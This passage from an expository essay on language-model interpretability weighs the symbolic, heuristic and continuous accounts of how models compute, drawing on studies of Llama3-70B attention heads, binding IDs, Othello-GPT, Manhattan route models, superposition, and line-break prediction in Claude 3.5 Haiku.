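Tensor products show that vectors can have something like constituents, although the parts don't sit side by side as letters do in a word. Whether this satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn depends partly on how literally one takes "part". They required that the structure cause the system's behaviour, and a network that reads fillers out by role arguably meets that requirement. Smolensky held that symbolic rules only approximate what such networks do. Because he chose the representation himself, his work doesn't show that language models learn one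 like it.

### Three kinds of attention head in Llama3-70B

The most direct evidence that a language model has learned something like variables comes from the ABA and ABB problems described at the start. Yang and colleagues proposed that Llama3-70B completes a prompt such as "dax wug dax, blick tiv blick, fep zorp" in three steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads.

In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace items with their roles. At the second "dax", such a head uses queries and keys to compare the current token with earlier ones, and finds a match in the first place of the example. On this hypothesis, the head fetches only the position of the match, whereas an ordinary copying head would fetch information about the token "dax". The head therefore adds the equivalent of "same as the first item" to the residual stream, and it would add the same thing at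 the second "blick".

In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next. Ordinary induction heads, which researchers had found earlier, find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Symbolic induction heads do something similar with roles. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the ends of the two complete examples, where the role was "same as the first item" each time, and predict that role again.

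In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the role back into a token. They use "first item" as a query, find the position in the unfinished example that matches it, and fetch "fep". Programmers call this step dereferencing, in which a program goes to the address of a piece of data and reads what is there.

To test the hypothesis, Yang and colleagues had to separate an item's role from its identity, so they used two kinds of patch. Both change how the model processes the prompt above, for which the right answer is "fep".

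| Prompt that supplies the patched state | Answer if the state carries a role | Answer if the state carries a token |
|---|---|---|
| "wug dax dax, tiv blick blick, zorp fep" | zorp | fep |
| "dax wug dax, blick tiv blick, zorp fep" | fep | zorp |

The prompt in the first row follows ABB, but each complete example ends in the same token as before and the right continuation is still "fep", so a patch that carried the token would not change the answer. If the patch carries the role "same as the second item", the model should look at the second item in its own unfinished example and produce "zorp", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The prompt in the second row follows ABA with the last two tokens swapped, so the role is unchanged and only a patch that carries the token should change the answer.

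The first kind of patch had an effect in early layers at the ends of the complete examples and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The second kind had one in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The hypothesis predicts this order. When the researchers patched heads one at a time, a fairly small number produced the effects, and these heads mostly drew on the text positions that the three steps require. For instance, symbol abstraction heads drew on the first item in ABA examples and on the second in ABB examples.

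Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across four prompts, which combined both rules with both orders of the last two tokens. If a head's output at the end of the prompt represents a role, it should be similar for the two ABA prompts, even though the correct answer is "fep" for one and "zorp" for the other. If it represents a token, it should be similar for prompts with the same answer, whatever the rule. The outputs of symbolic induction heads mostly grouped by role, and those of retrieval heads by token. The outputs of symbol abstraction heads, compared at the ends of the complete examples, also mostly grouped by role. But both kinds of role head showed some grouping by token, so their outputs are not perfectly abstract.

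In the ablation tests, the researchers disabled heads one group at a time, starting with those that had mattered most in the patching. For each of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

Together, these tests provide strong evidence that the model uses states that stand for roles, much stronger than a probe would provide. Yang and colleagues call the heads both necessary and sufficient for the task. They use "sufficient" to mean that changing a head's output changes the answer as predicted, which is weaker than showing that these heads could do the task with the rest of the model switched off. The patching used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the account doesn't cover the model's occasional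 failures.

It's also not clear what the roles are. Every example has three items, so "the first item" and "the item two places before the end" always refer to the same token, and patching between ABA and ABB can't distinguish the two roles. Calling such a state a variable suggests that it would still work if the examples were longer or had a different layout, but these experiments don't test that.

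### Tags that link names to facts

In ordinary text, a model has to keep track of which things go together. Given "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", it needs to answer "Thailand" when asked where Bob lives, even though "France" is also in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in models from the Pythia and LLaMA families in *How do language models bind entities in context?*. They concluded that every sufficiently large model they tested attaches a tag, called a binding ID, to each of the words it has to link.

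Roughly, the internal state at "Alice" is the sum of a vector for Alice and a tag vector for pair 1, and the state at "France" is the sum of a vector for France and a matching tag. Bob and Thailand get tags for pair 2. To say where Bob lives, the model finds the place whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by adding the difference between the two tags to the state at "Alice" and subtracting it from the state at "Bob". The model then answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France.

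The model adds the tag instead of multiplying by it, which is simpler than a tensor product. Addition is enough for a transformer because it keeps a separate vector for each text position and doesn't have to pack the whole structure into one. The tags also work partly like variables in a program, since the same tag can be attached to any name.

However, Feng and Steinhardt found that binding tags lie in a continuous space, and that the model distinguishes tags less reliably when they are close together. Because they aren't discrete, the tags are not classical symbols in the strict sense, though a model with only two pairs to track may behave as if they were.

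Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine language models on ten tasks in which the prompt contains groups of linked items, such as "Ann loves pie", and the model must answer a question like "Who loves pie?" Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models do this by position. A model would locate "pie" in the first group, then give the name in that group. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that this method works well for groups near the beginning and end of a list, but that in the middle of a longer list the positional signal becomes noisy and points to several neighbouring groups at once.

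The models make up for this with two other mechanisms. One is a lexical mechanism, which retrieves the item linked to the word in the question. This can't work when the answer comes before that word in the text, because these models only pass information forward, so the state at "Ann" contains nothing about the "pie" that follows. In such cases, the models use what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a reflexive mechanism, a direct pointer to "Ann" itself that later positions can pick up. To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers patched states between prompts designed so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer. A simple model that combined all three predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

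The language models therefore retrieve items less precisely than a computer program following a pointer, which identifies one memory location exactly, however many others there are. The models combine several cues, and one becomes less reliable as the list gets longer.

### How much like symbols are they?

The role states in Llama3-70B and the binding tags share two properties with classical symbols, both central to what variables do. One is abstraction from content, since the same state can stand for the first item whether that item is "dax" or "blick". The other is indirection, which lets the model work with the role or the tag first and look up the item later. Yang and colleagues note that the transformer design helps with both, because the queries and keys it uses to compare items are separate from the values it retrieves.

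They also partly supply the explanation that Goodale and Mascarenhas found missing from Lake and Baroni's work. If a model completes "dax wug dax" by a mechanism that does not depend on the particular tokens, then its ability to do the same with "fep zorp fep" is not a coincidence. The explanation is incomplete, however. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from the design of the system, but a transformer's design does not guarantee that it will acquire the mechanism, and Li and Webb's experiments suggest that this depends on how it was trained.

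The view also depends on how well the model abstracts from specific tokens, and this abstraction isn't exact. Yang and colleagues suggest that the leftover token information might explain why language models reason better about some contents than others. People do that too, so the researchers still hold that the model processes symbols, though only approximately. A classical theorist can say that people have exact rules and make errors because of limits on memory and attention, since they do better with more time or with pencil and paper. That defence is harder to apply to Llama3-70B, because the traces of the token are in the states that are supposed to be the symbols.

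A bigger gap is nesting, because all the structures in these experiments are flat, either three items in a row or a list of pairs. Symbol systems were attractive in the first place because one structure can be part of another, as "John loves the girl" is part of "Mary thinks that John loves the girl". The work on ABA problems and binding tags doesn't show that a bound structure can itself fill a role in another structure. No physical system can nest without limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a classical machine can handle deeper structures if given more memory, whereas adding memory to a neural network means adding units, which turns it into a different network. That contrast no longer holds as they stated it, because a transformer can use a longer text as additional memory without any change to its weights. This shows that the model has room for deeper structures, but not whether it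 builds them.

It's also uncertain how widely a model reuses these mechanisms. In a classical system, the symbol for John is the same in every thought about him, and the rule for "P and Q" applies to any subject. Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which are internal summaries of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The correlation between the two measures was 0.82. Function vectors occur in many kinds of task, but the researchers calculated both measures on ABA and ABB problems, so the overlap doesn't show that the heads have the same function in other tasks. Feng and Steinhardt provide better evidence for reuse. They found that binding tags from one task could work in some others, although they also found a multiple-choice task that a model solved in a different way.

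## The view that models are collections of heuristics

A model that uses binding tags for some tasks and a different method for a multiple-choice task may use separate methods for much of what it does. According to the heuristics view, models are generally organised this way. A model contains a very large number of local rules, none of them reliable across a whole task. But many rules apply to any given input, and their contributions add up, so the right answer usually gets the highest score.

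A model could choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by adding up scores from simple rules. One rule might add 1 to the score for "is" when the nearest noun is singular, another might add 2 to "are" when the sentence opens with "the" and a plural noun, and a third might add 1 to "are" when "keys" appears anywhere. "Are" then scores 3 and "is" scores 1, and the softmax function converts these scores into a probability of about 88% for "are". After "The label on the keys", only the rule about "keys" applies, so the model wrongly prefers "are". None of these rules identifies the grammatical subject, but together they would often pick the verb that agrees with it.

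Heuristics can apply to new sentences, whereas a system that had memorised its answers could respond only to sentences it had stored. Heuristics are also more flexible than n-gram rules, because they can respond to internal states produced by other heuristics. An algorithm for choosing the right verb form would follow the same steps for every sentence, finding the subject and then checking its number. A model that uses a collection of heuristics chooses the right verb for different reasons in different sentences, and fails where it has no suitable heuristic.

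### How much the view claims

The boldest version of this view holds that a neural network contains only heuristics, and that learning more of them, and better ways to combine them, would be enough for general intelligence. A heuristic here is any simple, understandable function the network has learned, such as a logical test or a lookup. Heuristics in later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The problem is that any computation can be broken down into functions like these if there is no limit on their number.

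Defenders of the view admit this, but answer that the claim worth testing is that people could understand a model once researchers had broken it down into heuristics. That doesn't follow from each heuristic being simple. A logic gate is easy to understand, yet nobody could work out what a computer is doing from a list of its gates. To be testable, the claim would need a specific limit, such as that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others. Defenders have preferred to wait for more experiments before setting such limits, so for now the bold version of the view rules out very little.

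GPT-4 can decode rot-13 and similar ciphers with other shifts, but it does unusually well at rot-13, the most common one in its training text, which looks like a special-purpose heuristic. It also does better at small shifts than at most larger ones. Some people take this as a sign of real but error-prone reasoning, since each extra step is another chance to go wrong. A defender of heuristics can reply that the model has rules that turn a into b, b into c and so on, with a limited ability to chain them. But applying such rules as many times as the shift requires is close to running an algorithm, so the two sides hardly disagree about the mechanism.

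A more specific version of the view is based on the network's architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces each token, but it can do a vast number of computations in parallel. On this version, a model is a bit like Blockhead's table with short computations in place of finished replies, and it chains them together by writing out its reasoning. The token seems to be the weak point in this chain, because it carries only about ten bits from one step to the next. Critics correctly reply that attention also lets later positions read the internal states of earlier positions, which is a much wider channel, though each layer can read only what the layers before it have computed. Critics also object that chained short computations can produce almost any behaviour, so the limited depth of each step doesn't make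 the model as a whole shallow.

### A network trained on Othello

The most closely studied example is a small network trained only on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" from 20 million games of random legal play. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc was one token. The training data contained no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

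On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, although none of the test games had been in the training data.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty more than 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about a quarter of the time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this result didn't impress her at first, because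 a powerful enough probe could compute the board from a compressed list of moves even if Othello-GPT didn't represent the board itself.

Intervening on the network's activations gives better evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with the opposite colour, then let the network continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. It averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had not affected the predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered boards, so the network can't have memorised their legal moves. The average there was 0.06 errors.

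Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. To recover the disc's colour, a probe must also use whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the right colour in all four cases. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer.

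The simpler code also made intervention easier. Adding a single vector at each layer was enough to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", after which the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors. The same method could erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove these findings, and that the findings changed her mind about whether the network contains the board state.

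However, the board state doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board state. As the board fills up, more of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. But editing the board state late in a game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit, so the network was still using it. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it later.

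### The rules behind the board

These experiments did not show how Othello-GPT computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. In 2024 a group of student researchers in a training programme with Nanda looked for the mechanisms. They concluded that the network probably computes the board by combining many rules that each cover a small area. Mitchell discusses this conclusion at length.

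One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. An earlier neuron suppresses it when B4 is empty. The rule is reasonable because a disc on A4 may well have trapped the discs next to it, but it is sometimes wrong because the move can be legal by trapping discs along a different line. When it is wrong, other rules outweigh it in later layers, and the network usually still represents the board correctly. The neuron also doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, whereas a programmer would write one rule for every square and direction.

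The students found something similar in the step from board to moves. There are 1,036 local arrangements of discs that make some move legal. In the network's middle and later layers, 610 neurons each detected a group of these arrangements almost perfectly, and neurons in just three layers covered about three quarters of all the arrangements. Disabling these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and had almost no effect on other squares. One would expect such a small effect if many rules contribute to each prediction. In the last layer, disabling the neurons instead raised the probability of the move by 15%.

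Other neurons mainly respond to how many moves the players have made. That could help because corner squares, for example, can't be legal in the first few moves. The analysis was an interim report, and the students couldn't rule out that the network contains a compact algorithm alongside the rules. Mitchell notes that, as far as she knew, it had not been peer reviewed. Still, the students' evidence is more specific than the general arguments for heuristics, because they identified particular rules and tested what some of the neurons did.

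### Why the same network fits both descriptions

Othello-GPT became a standard example both for people who think language models contain world models and for people who think they contain only heuristics. Each side is right about part of the mechanism. The network has a world model in the sense that an intermediate state encodes each square of the board, and the network uses this state to predict moves. But it relies on heuristics both to compute the state and to use it. The network can represent the board accurately by combining many rules that are individually unreliable.

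But Othello-GPT is more than a collection of unconnected heuristics, because its rules share a board code. Many rules write to the code for a square, and many others read from it. When a researcher flips one disc in the code, every prediction that depends on that disc changes accordingly, even if the resulting board can't occur in a real game. No single edit would have this effect if each rule went straight from a pattern of moves to a prediction.

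It's also not obvious that Othello-GPT could have used a tidier method. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, which may take 60 updates in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. It can't start from the finished board at the previous move, because that board isn't complete until some middle layer, and the current board has to be ready by the same layer. So the network has to work on many moves and squares at once, using partial results that are probably but not certainly right.

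A systematic program can look like a collection of heuristics if it runs in parallel. Suppose a program loops over every square and every direction to check for a trapped line. If a machine did all the checks at once, an observer would see hundreds of separate local tests and no loop. Similarly, a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's rules, as the loop generates all the checks. If the A4 neuron had a counterpart for every similar position, the collection would be an algorithm written out in full. The students found that this neuron's rule doesn't transfer to other positions, but those positions could still have their own counterparts, and nobody has shown whether the whole collection has a short description.

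Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. Without supervision, they could match the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models. This strengthens the case that models trained on Othello encode the board, but different models could compute similar features using quite different rules.

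### Directions through Manhattan

A model's internal representation of a game board might work in most tests but still be inconsistent in ways that ordinary tests miss. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. The program keeps no record of the board, but checking one move at a time can't distinguish it from a player who does.

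They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. A compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner with the same destination ahead. A model that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after both. A distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and measures whether the model allows the continuations that are possible from one state but not the other.

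The main experiment used routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next direction, such as north or east, given the origin, the destination and the directions so far. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps whose distances were slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The larger models had 1.5 billion parameters. For new pairs of origins and destinations, nearly all the routes they produced were valid, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible.

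| Training routes | Probe finds current location | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen direction with a random valid one at the same intersection. In the 1% condition, each step had a 1% chance of being replaced. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes this as blocking 1% of the streets, which is a slightly different test. The training routes for the shortest-route model averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of its test routes would have included at least one detour, and about a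 third failed. A single detour was therefore apparently enough to make most of the affected routes fail, although the street map hadn't changed and a route to the destination always remained.

A model trained on shortest routes has seen no examples of drivers going the wrong way and recovering, so its failure to recover is not surprising. The failure still supports the heuristics view, because a system with a working map could recover without such examples by finding its new position and planning from there.

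Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's directions. The maps had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. A few wrong directions alone do not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors, at the same rate as the model's, to correct routes, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

However, the map in their main illustration comes from the random-walk model, which handled detours almost perfectly. Even when half its choices were replaced at random, 97% of its routes were valid. So a model can have an incoherent implied map and still cope well with disruption. The compression test is also strict. A model fails on a pair of histories if, in even one of 30 sampled continuations, it gives a direction a probability above 1% after one history but not after the other. A low score shows that the model's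 predictions at a place depend partly on the route taken there, but it doesn't measure how much this matters in use.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on about 112,000 tournament games. The random-game version scored 0.98 on compression and almost perfectly on distinction, and detours hardly affected it. The tournament version scored 0.00 on compression, and when 10% of its moves were replaced, it completed only 5% of games legally. The random-game version is the kind of network that the students described as a collection of heuristics. Local rules can therefore form a coherent model of a small world, and brittleness does not reliably indicate whether a network uses them.

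General-purpose language models did worse on simple puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the eight models tested ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers could only question them through prompts, so the inconsistency might have come from how the models answered rather than how they represented the seats.

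### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and other researchers used a different kind of test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), based on the history of astronomy. Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force that acts between any two bodies,

$F = G\,m_1 m_2 / r^2$,

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, which a description of ellipses does not. A transformer that predicts planetary positions accurately might have learned something like Newton's law, or only something that works for orbits.

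The test relies on how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. If its internal organisation reflects Newton's law, it should predict forces correctly after seeing a few examples. The researchers call this tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another an inductive bias. Their model predicted orbits very well but showed no bias towards Newtonian forces. When they searched for a formula to fit its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a GPT-2-sized transformer and up to 20 billion training tokens, and that the reason was still unclear.

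This is good evidence against one world model. It's weaker evidence for heuristics, because a model could also fail the test if it had learned Kepler's ellipses, a compact and general description that doesn't involve force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* leaves open what the model had learned instead, but it reports that models with more of the right bias did better when the researchers trained them further on new tasks that depend on the same laws.

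### Does a patchwork count as a world model?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models lack world models. He defines these in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* as stable internal representations of things in some part of the world, which the system can keep up to date. Ordinary chess programs have such a model, an explicit record of which piece is on which square. Language models can recite standard chess openings, but Marcus reports that they tend to get lost by the middle of a game and make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. OpenAI's o3, a newer model at the time, also made illegal moves.

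Marcus accepts Othello as the only solid case he has seen of a generative system with a full model of even modest complexity, and regards it as an exception. His chess examples show that language models failed to use rules they could state, but not what the models represented internally. In a note, he cites work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt suggesting that language models can encode a small set of facts correctly and still report them wrongly, though he suspects that the encoding also fails as the facts become more complex. If a model can have the right internal state and still give the wrong answer, an illegal move doesn't prove that it lacks an internal representation of the board. Newer models have also replaced the ones he discusses.

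Mitchell asks for more than Marcus does in one respect. She thinks a world model should have a causal role and also be abstract and easy for the system to use. She compares it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes it easy to work out where the planets will be. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted their positions fairly well, but by adding circles upon circles, and she thinks Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's system if the students are right. It couldn't adapt to a 10 × 10 board, for example. That test is a little unfair, since the network has no tokens for the extra squares. But her general point holds, because rules tied to particular squares would be of little use on a larger board even if someone added the tokens.

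She concludes that there is no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in large language models. She also mentions that researchers have found similar collections of heuristics in how models do arithmetic. Quanta Magazine goes further, saying that today's generative AI systems appear to learn disconnected rules of thumb instead of world models. The word "disconnected" is hard to reconcile with the Othello experiments, where the rules use a common code for the board. The article also calls the Manhattan route-finder a language model, although it was trained only on routes.

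This evidence comes mostly from small networks trained on a single task, so it may not apply to language models. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, which is small for a language model but large for one board game, so training may not have pushed it towards a compact solution. A language model uses the same weights for many subjects and may gain more from reusable mechanisms, but a large model also has far more room for special cases. These opposing effects are a reason not to generalise from Othello in either direction. The seating puzzles did involve general-purpose models, and the results suggest that broad training had not made their answers consistent.

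Another reply is that people may also rely on partial and inconsistent models. A taxi driver can navigate a city expertly and still draw a poor map of it, and most of us would struggle to explain how a bicycle stays upright. If such models are enough for human competence, finding them in a network doesn't show that the network merely imitates understanding. Mitchell agrees that people probably mix abstract models with heuristics, but she thinks the mix differs from a language model's. In her view, people have little working memory and live in changing surroundings, so they have to abstract instead of relying on thousands of stored special cases. She thinks a language model's enormous capacity is part of the reason it abstracts less, and she suggests that AI systems may need constraints similar to ours before they generalise as people do.

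## The view that computation is continuous and rules only approximate it

The binding tags in language models and the board code in Othello-GPT both consist of numbers that vary continuously. On the continuous view, an exact account of what a network does must describe those numbers, and any description in terms of rules is an approximation, whether it uses a few general rules or thousands of local ones. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) is the classic statement of this view.

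Smolensky distinguished two levels of describing a network. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as "voltage" or "past tense". The subconceptual level uses the activation values of individual units and the strengths of the connections between them. A concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Exact equations govern the units, but Smolensky hypothesised that a description in terms of concepts will generally be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared the conceptual level to classical mechanics and the subconceptual level to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball extremely well but fails for an electron in an atom, and quantum mechanics explains why it works for the ball. Similarly, a theory of networks should explain where rules are a good approximation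 and where they fail.

He made this claim about intuitive abilities, such as perception and fluent speech. He accepted that symbolic rules describe fairly closely how someone consciously follows instructions, such as a beginner working through a physics problem.

### A network that seems to obey Ohm's law

Smolensky's best illustration is a network that he and Riley built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether the current, the voltages and the resistances rise, fall or stay the same. Each unit in another set represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. By Ohm's law, for example, if the resistance rises and the current stays the same, the voltage must rise.

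No single unit or connection contains Ohm's law. Each connection is a soft constraint, meaning it favours a certain value but other connections can outweigh it. The units change their values hundreds of times until the network settles on the combination that best satisfies the constraints.

Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer, as if it contained Ohm's law as a rule. It settles the parts of the answer in roughly the order a rule-based program would derive them. But if the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can and violates Ohm's law where it has to. With too little time, it sometimes gets a well-posed question wrong. Ohm's law describes the network's answers under ideal conditions, while the soft constraints explain both those answers and the departures from them. Smolensky and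 Riley put the knowledge into this network by hand, so it shows that a continuous system can behave this way, but it doesn't show that trained networks do.

### Approximating rules and implementing them

A laptop also runs on voltages that vary continuously, but engineers design its circuits so that small variations make no difference. A programmer can predict what a program will print without knowing the voltages, unless the hardware fails. If a language model implemented a symbol system in this way, a symbolic program would describe its behaviour completely and exactly, and its vectors would be an engineering detail. Smolensky wrote that if the best network models of the mind turned out like this, his hypothesis would be false.

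He also rejected the argument that networks must be symbolic because ordinary computers can simulate them. The symbols in such a simulation stand for activation values and connection strengths, not concepts, so the simulation doesn't show that rules over concepts describe the network.

The difference affects what counts as a part of a thought. If we subtract a network's pattern for "cup without coffee" from its pattern for "cup with coffee", the remainder represents coffee, but it includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from "can with coffee" gives a different pattern. These patterns overlap enough to have similar effects, but none of them is *the* symbol for coffee. A classical system uses the same symbol for coffee in every context.

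We can therefore test whether a model implements a rule or only approximates it by checking whether the model's behaviour varies with details the rule leaves out. Llama3-70B's role states, for example, carry traces of particular tokens. If these traces affect how well the model reasons, as Yang and colleagues suggested, a rule like "repeat the first item" is an approximation in Smolensky's sense.

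The 1988 account applies only partly to transformers. Smolensky assumed that a network's state changes continuously over time, and he treated the separate steps of a computer simulation as a convenient simplification. A transformer computes in separate steps, layer by layer, and outputs discrete tokens. Only the states in between take continuous values. For language models, the view is therefore that vectors and operations on them best explain what happens between one token and the next. Smolensky framed the issue as a question of which description is most useful for analysis, because discrete and continuous machines can simulate each other.

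### More features than dimensions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, every feature is a direction. The distance along that direction gives the feature's strength, and the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. A later component reads a feature by taking the inner product of the state with the feature's direction.

Like the roles in a tensor product, features don't interfere with one another if their directions are at right angles, but a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 such directions. Models seem to encode more features than that by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition in 2022. These features do interfere with one another. For example, a model that has to fit three features into two dimensions can space them evenly, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at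 (−0.5, −0.87).

| Features present | State | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, a component that ignores negative readings gets the right result. When A and B are both present, each appears at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, leaving the same state as if none were present. So superposition works well only if few of the features that share a space occur together. Interference is much weaker in large spaces, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03, compared with −0.5 here.

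Superposition supports the continuous view in one respect. A natural conceptual description of the state, a list of the features present, leaves out the interference between them, which can affect what the model does next.

### Circles and onions

Some features need more than one direction. A model can place the days of the week on a circle, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart, so that moving forward two days means turning by about 103 degrees from any starting day. A line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. Neither coordinate of the circle is enough by itself. If Monday is at the far right, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position and differ only in height.

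Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found such circles for days and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When they changed the position on the circle in Mistral and Llama as the models answered questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?", the answers changed accordingly, so these models use the circle to work out the day. Some networks use related trigonometric methods for ordinary addition. Other researchers have found curved arrangements for colours and twentieth-century years.

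Circular features contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the broader claim that models add features together and read them with inner products. Csordás and colleagues (2024) reported a stronger exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence and then repeat it. These networks read one item at a time and keep only a single state vector. The larger networks stored the items in separate subspaces, as the linear hypothesis predicts. The smallest used the same directions for every position but stored the items at different magnitudes, which they called an onion representation.

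As a rough illustration, the number 7.35 can store the sequence 7, 3, 5. We can read the 7 from the largest part, subtract it, and then read the 3 and the 5 in the same way, much like peeling an onion. No direction stands for "the second item is 3", so a researcher who looked only for directions would miss the code. An onion representation is therefore a problem for the linear hypothesis, but not for the continuous view, because the code depends on fine differences in magnitude. It is less useful in a transformer for storing recent text, since a transformer keeps a separate vector for every position.

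### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed example of a language model computing with curves. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, as in many emails and computer files. The model receives only tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains, so it can't see when a line is full as a person can. It still adapted to widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

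One of their prompts limited lines to 50 characters, and its current line had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To do this correctly, it has to count the characters in the current line, work out the limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

The count starts from the token embeddings, which carry information about each token's length. In the first layer, several attention heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break. Each head roughly multiplies that number by an average of four characters per token, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter. The estimates are crude, but the heads specialise in different stretches of the line, and heads in the second layer refine the result. Five heads in the first layer account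 for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

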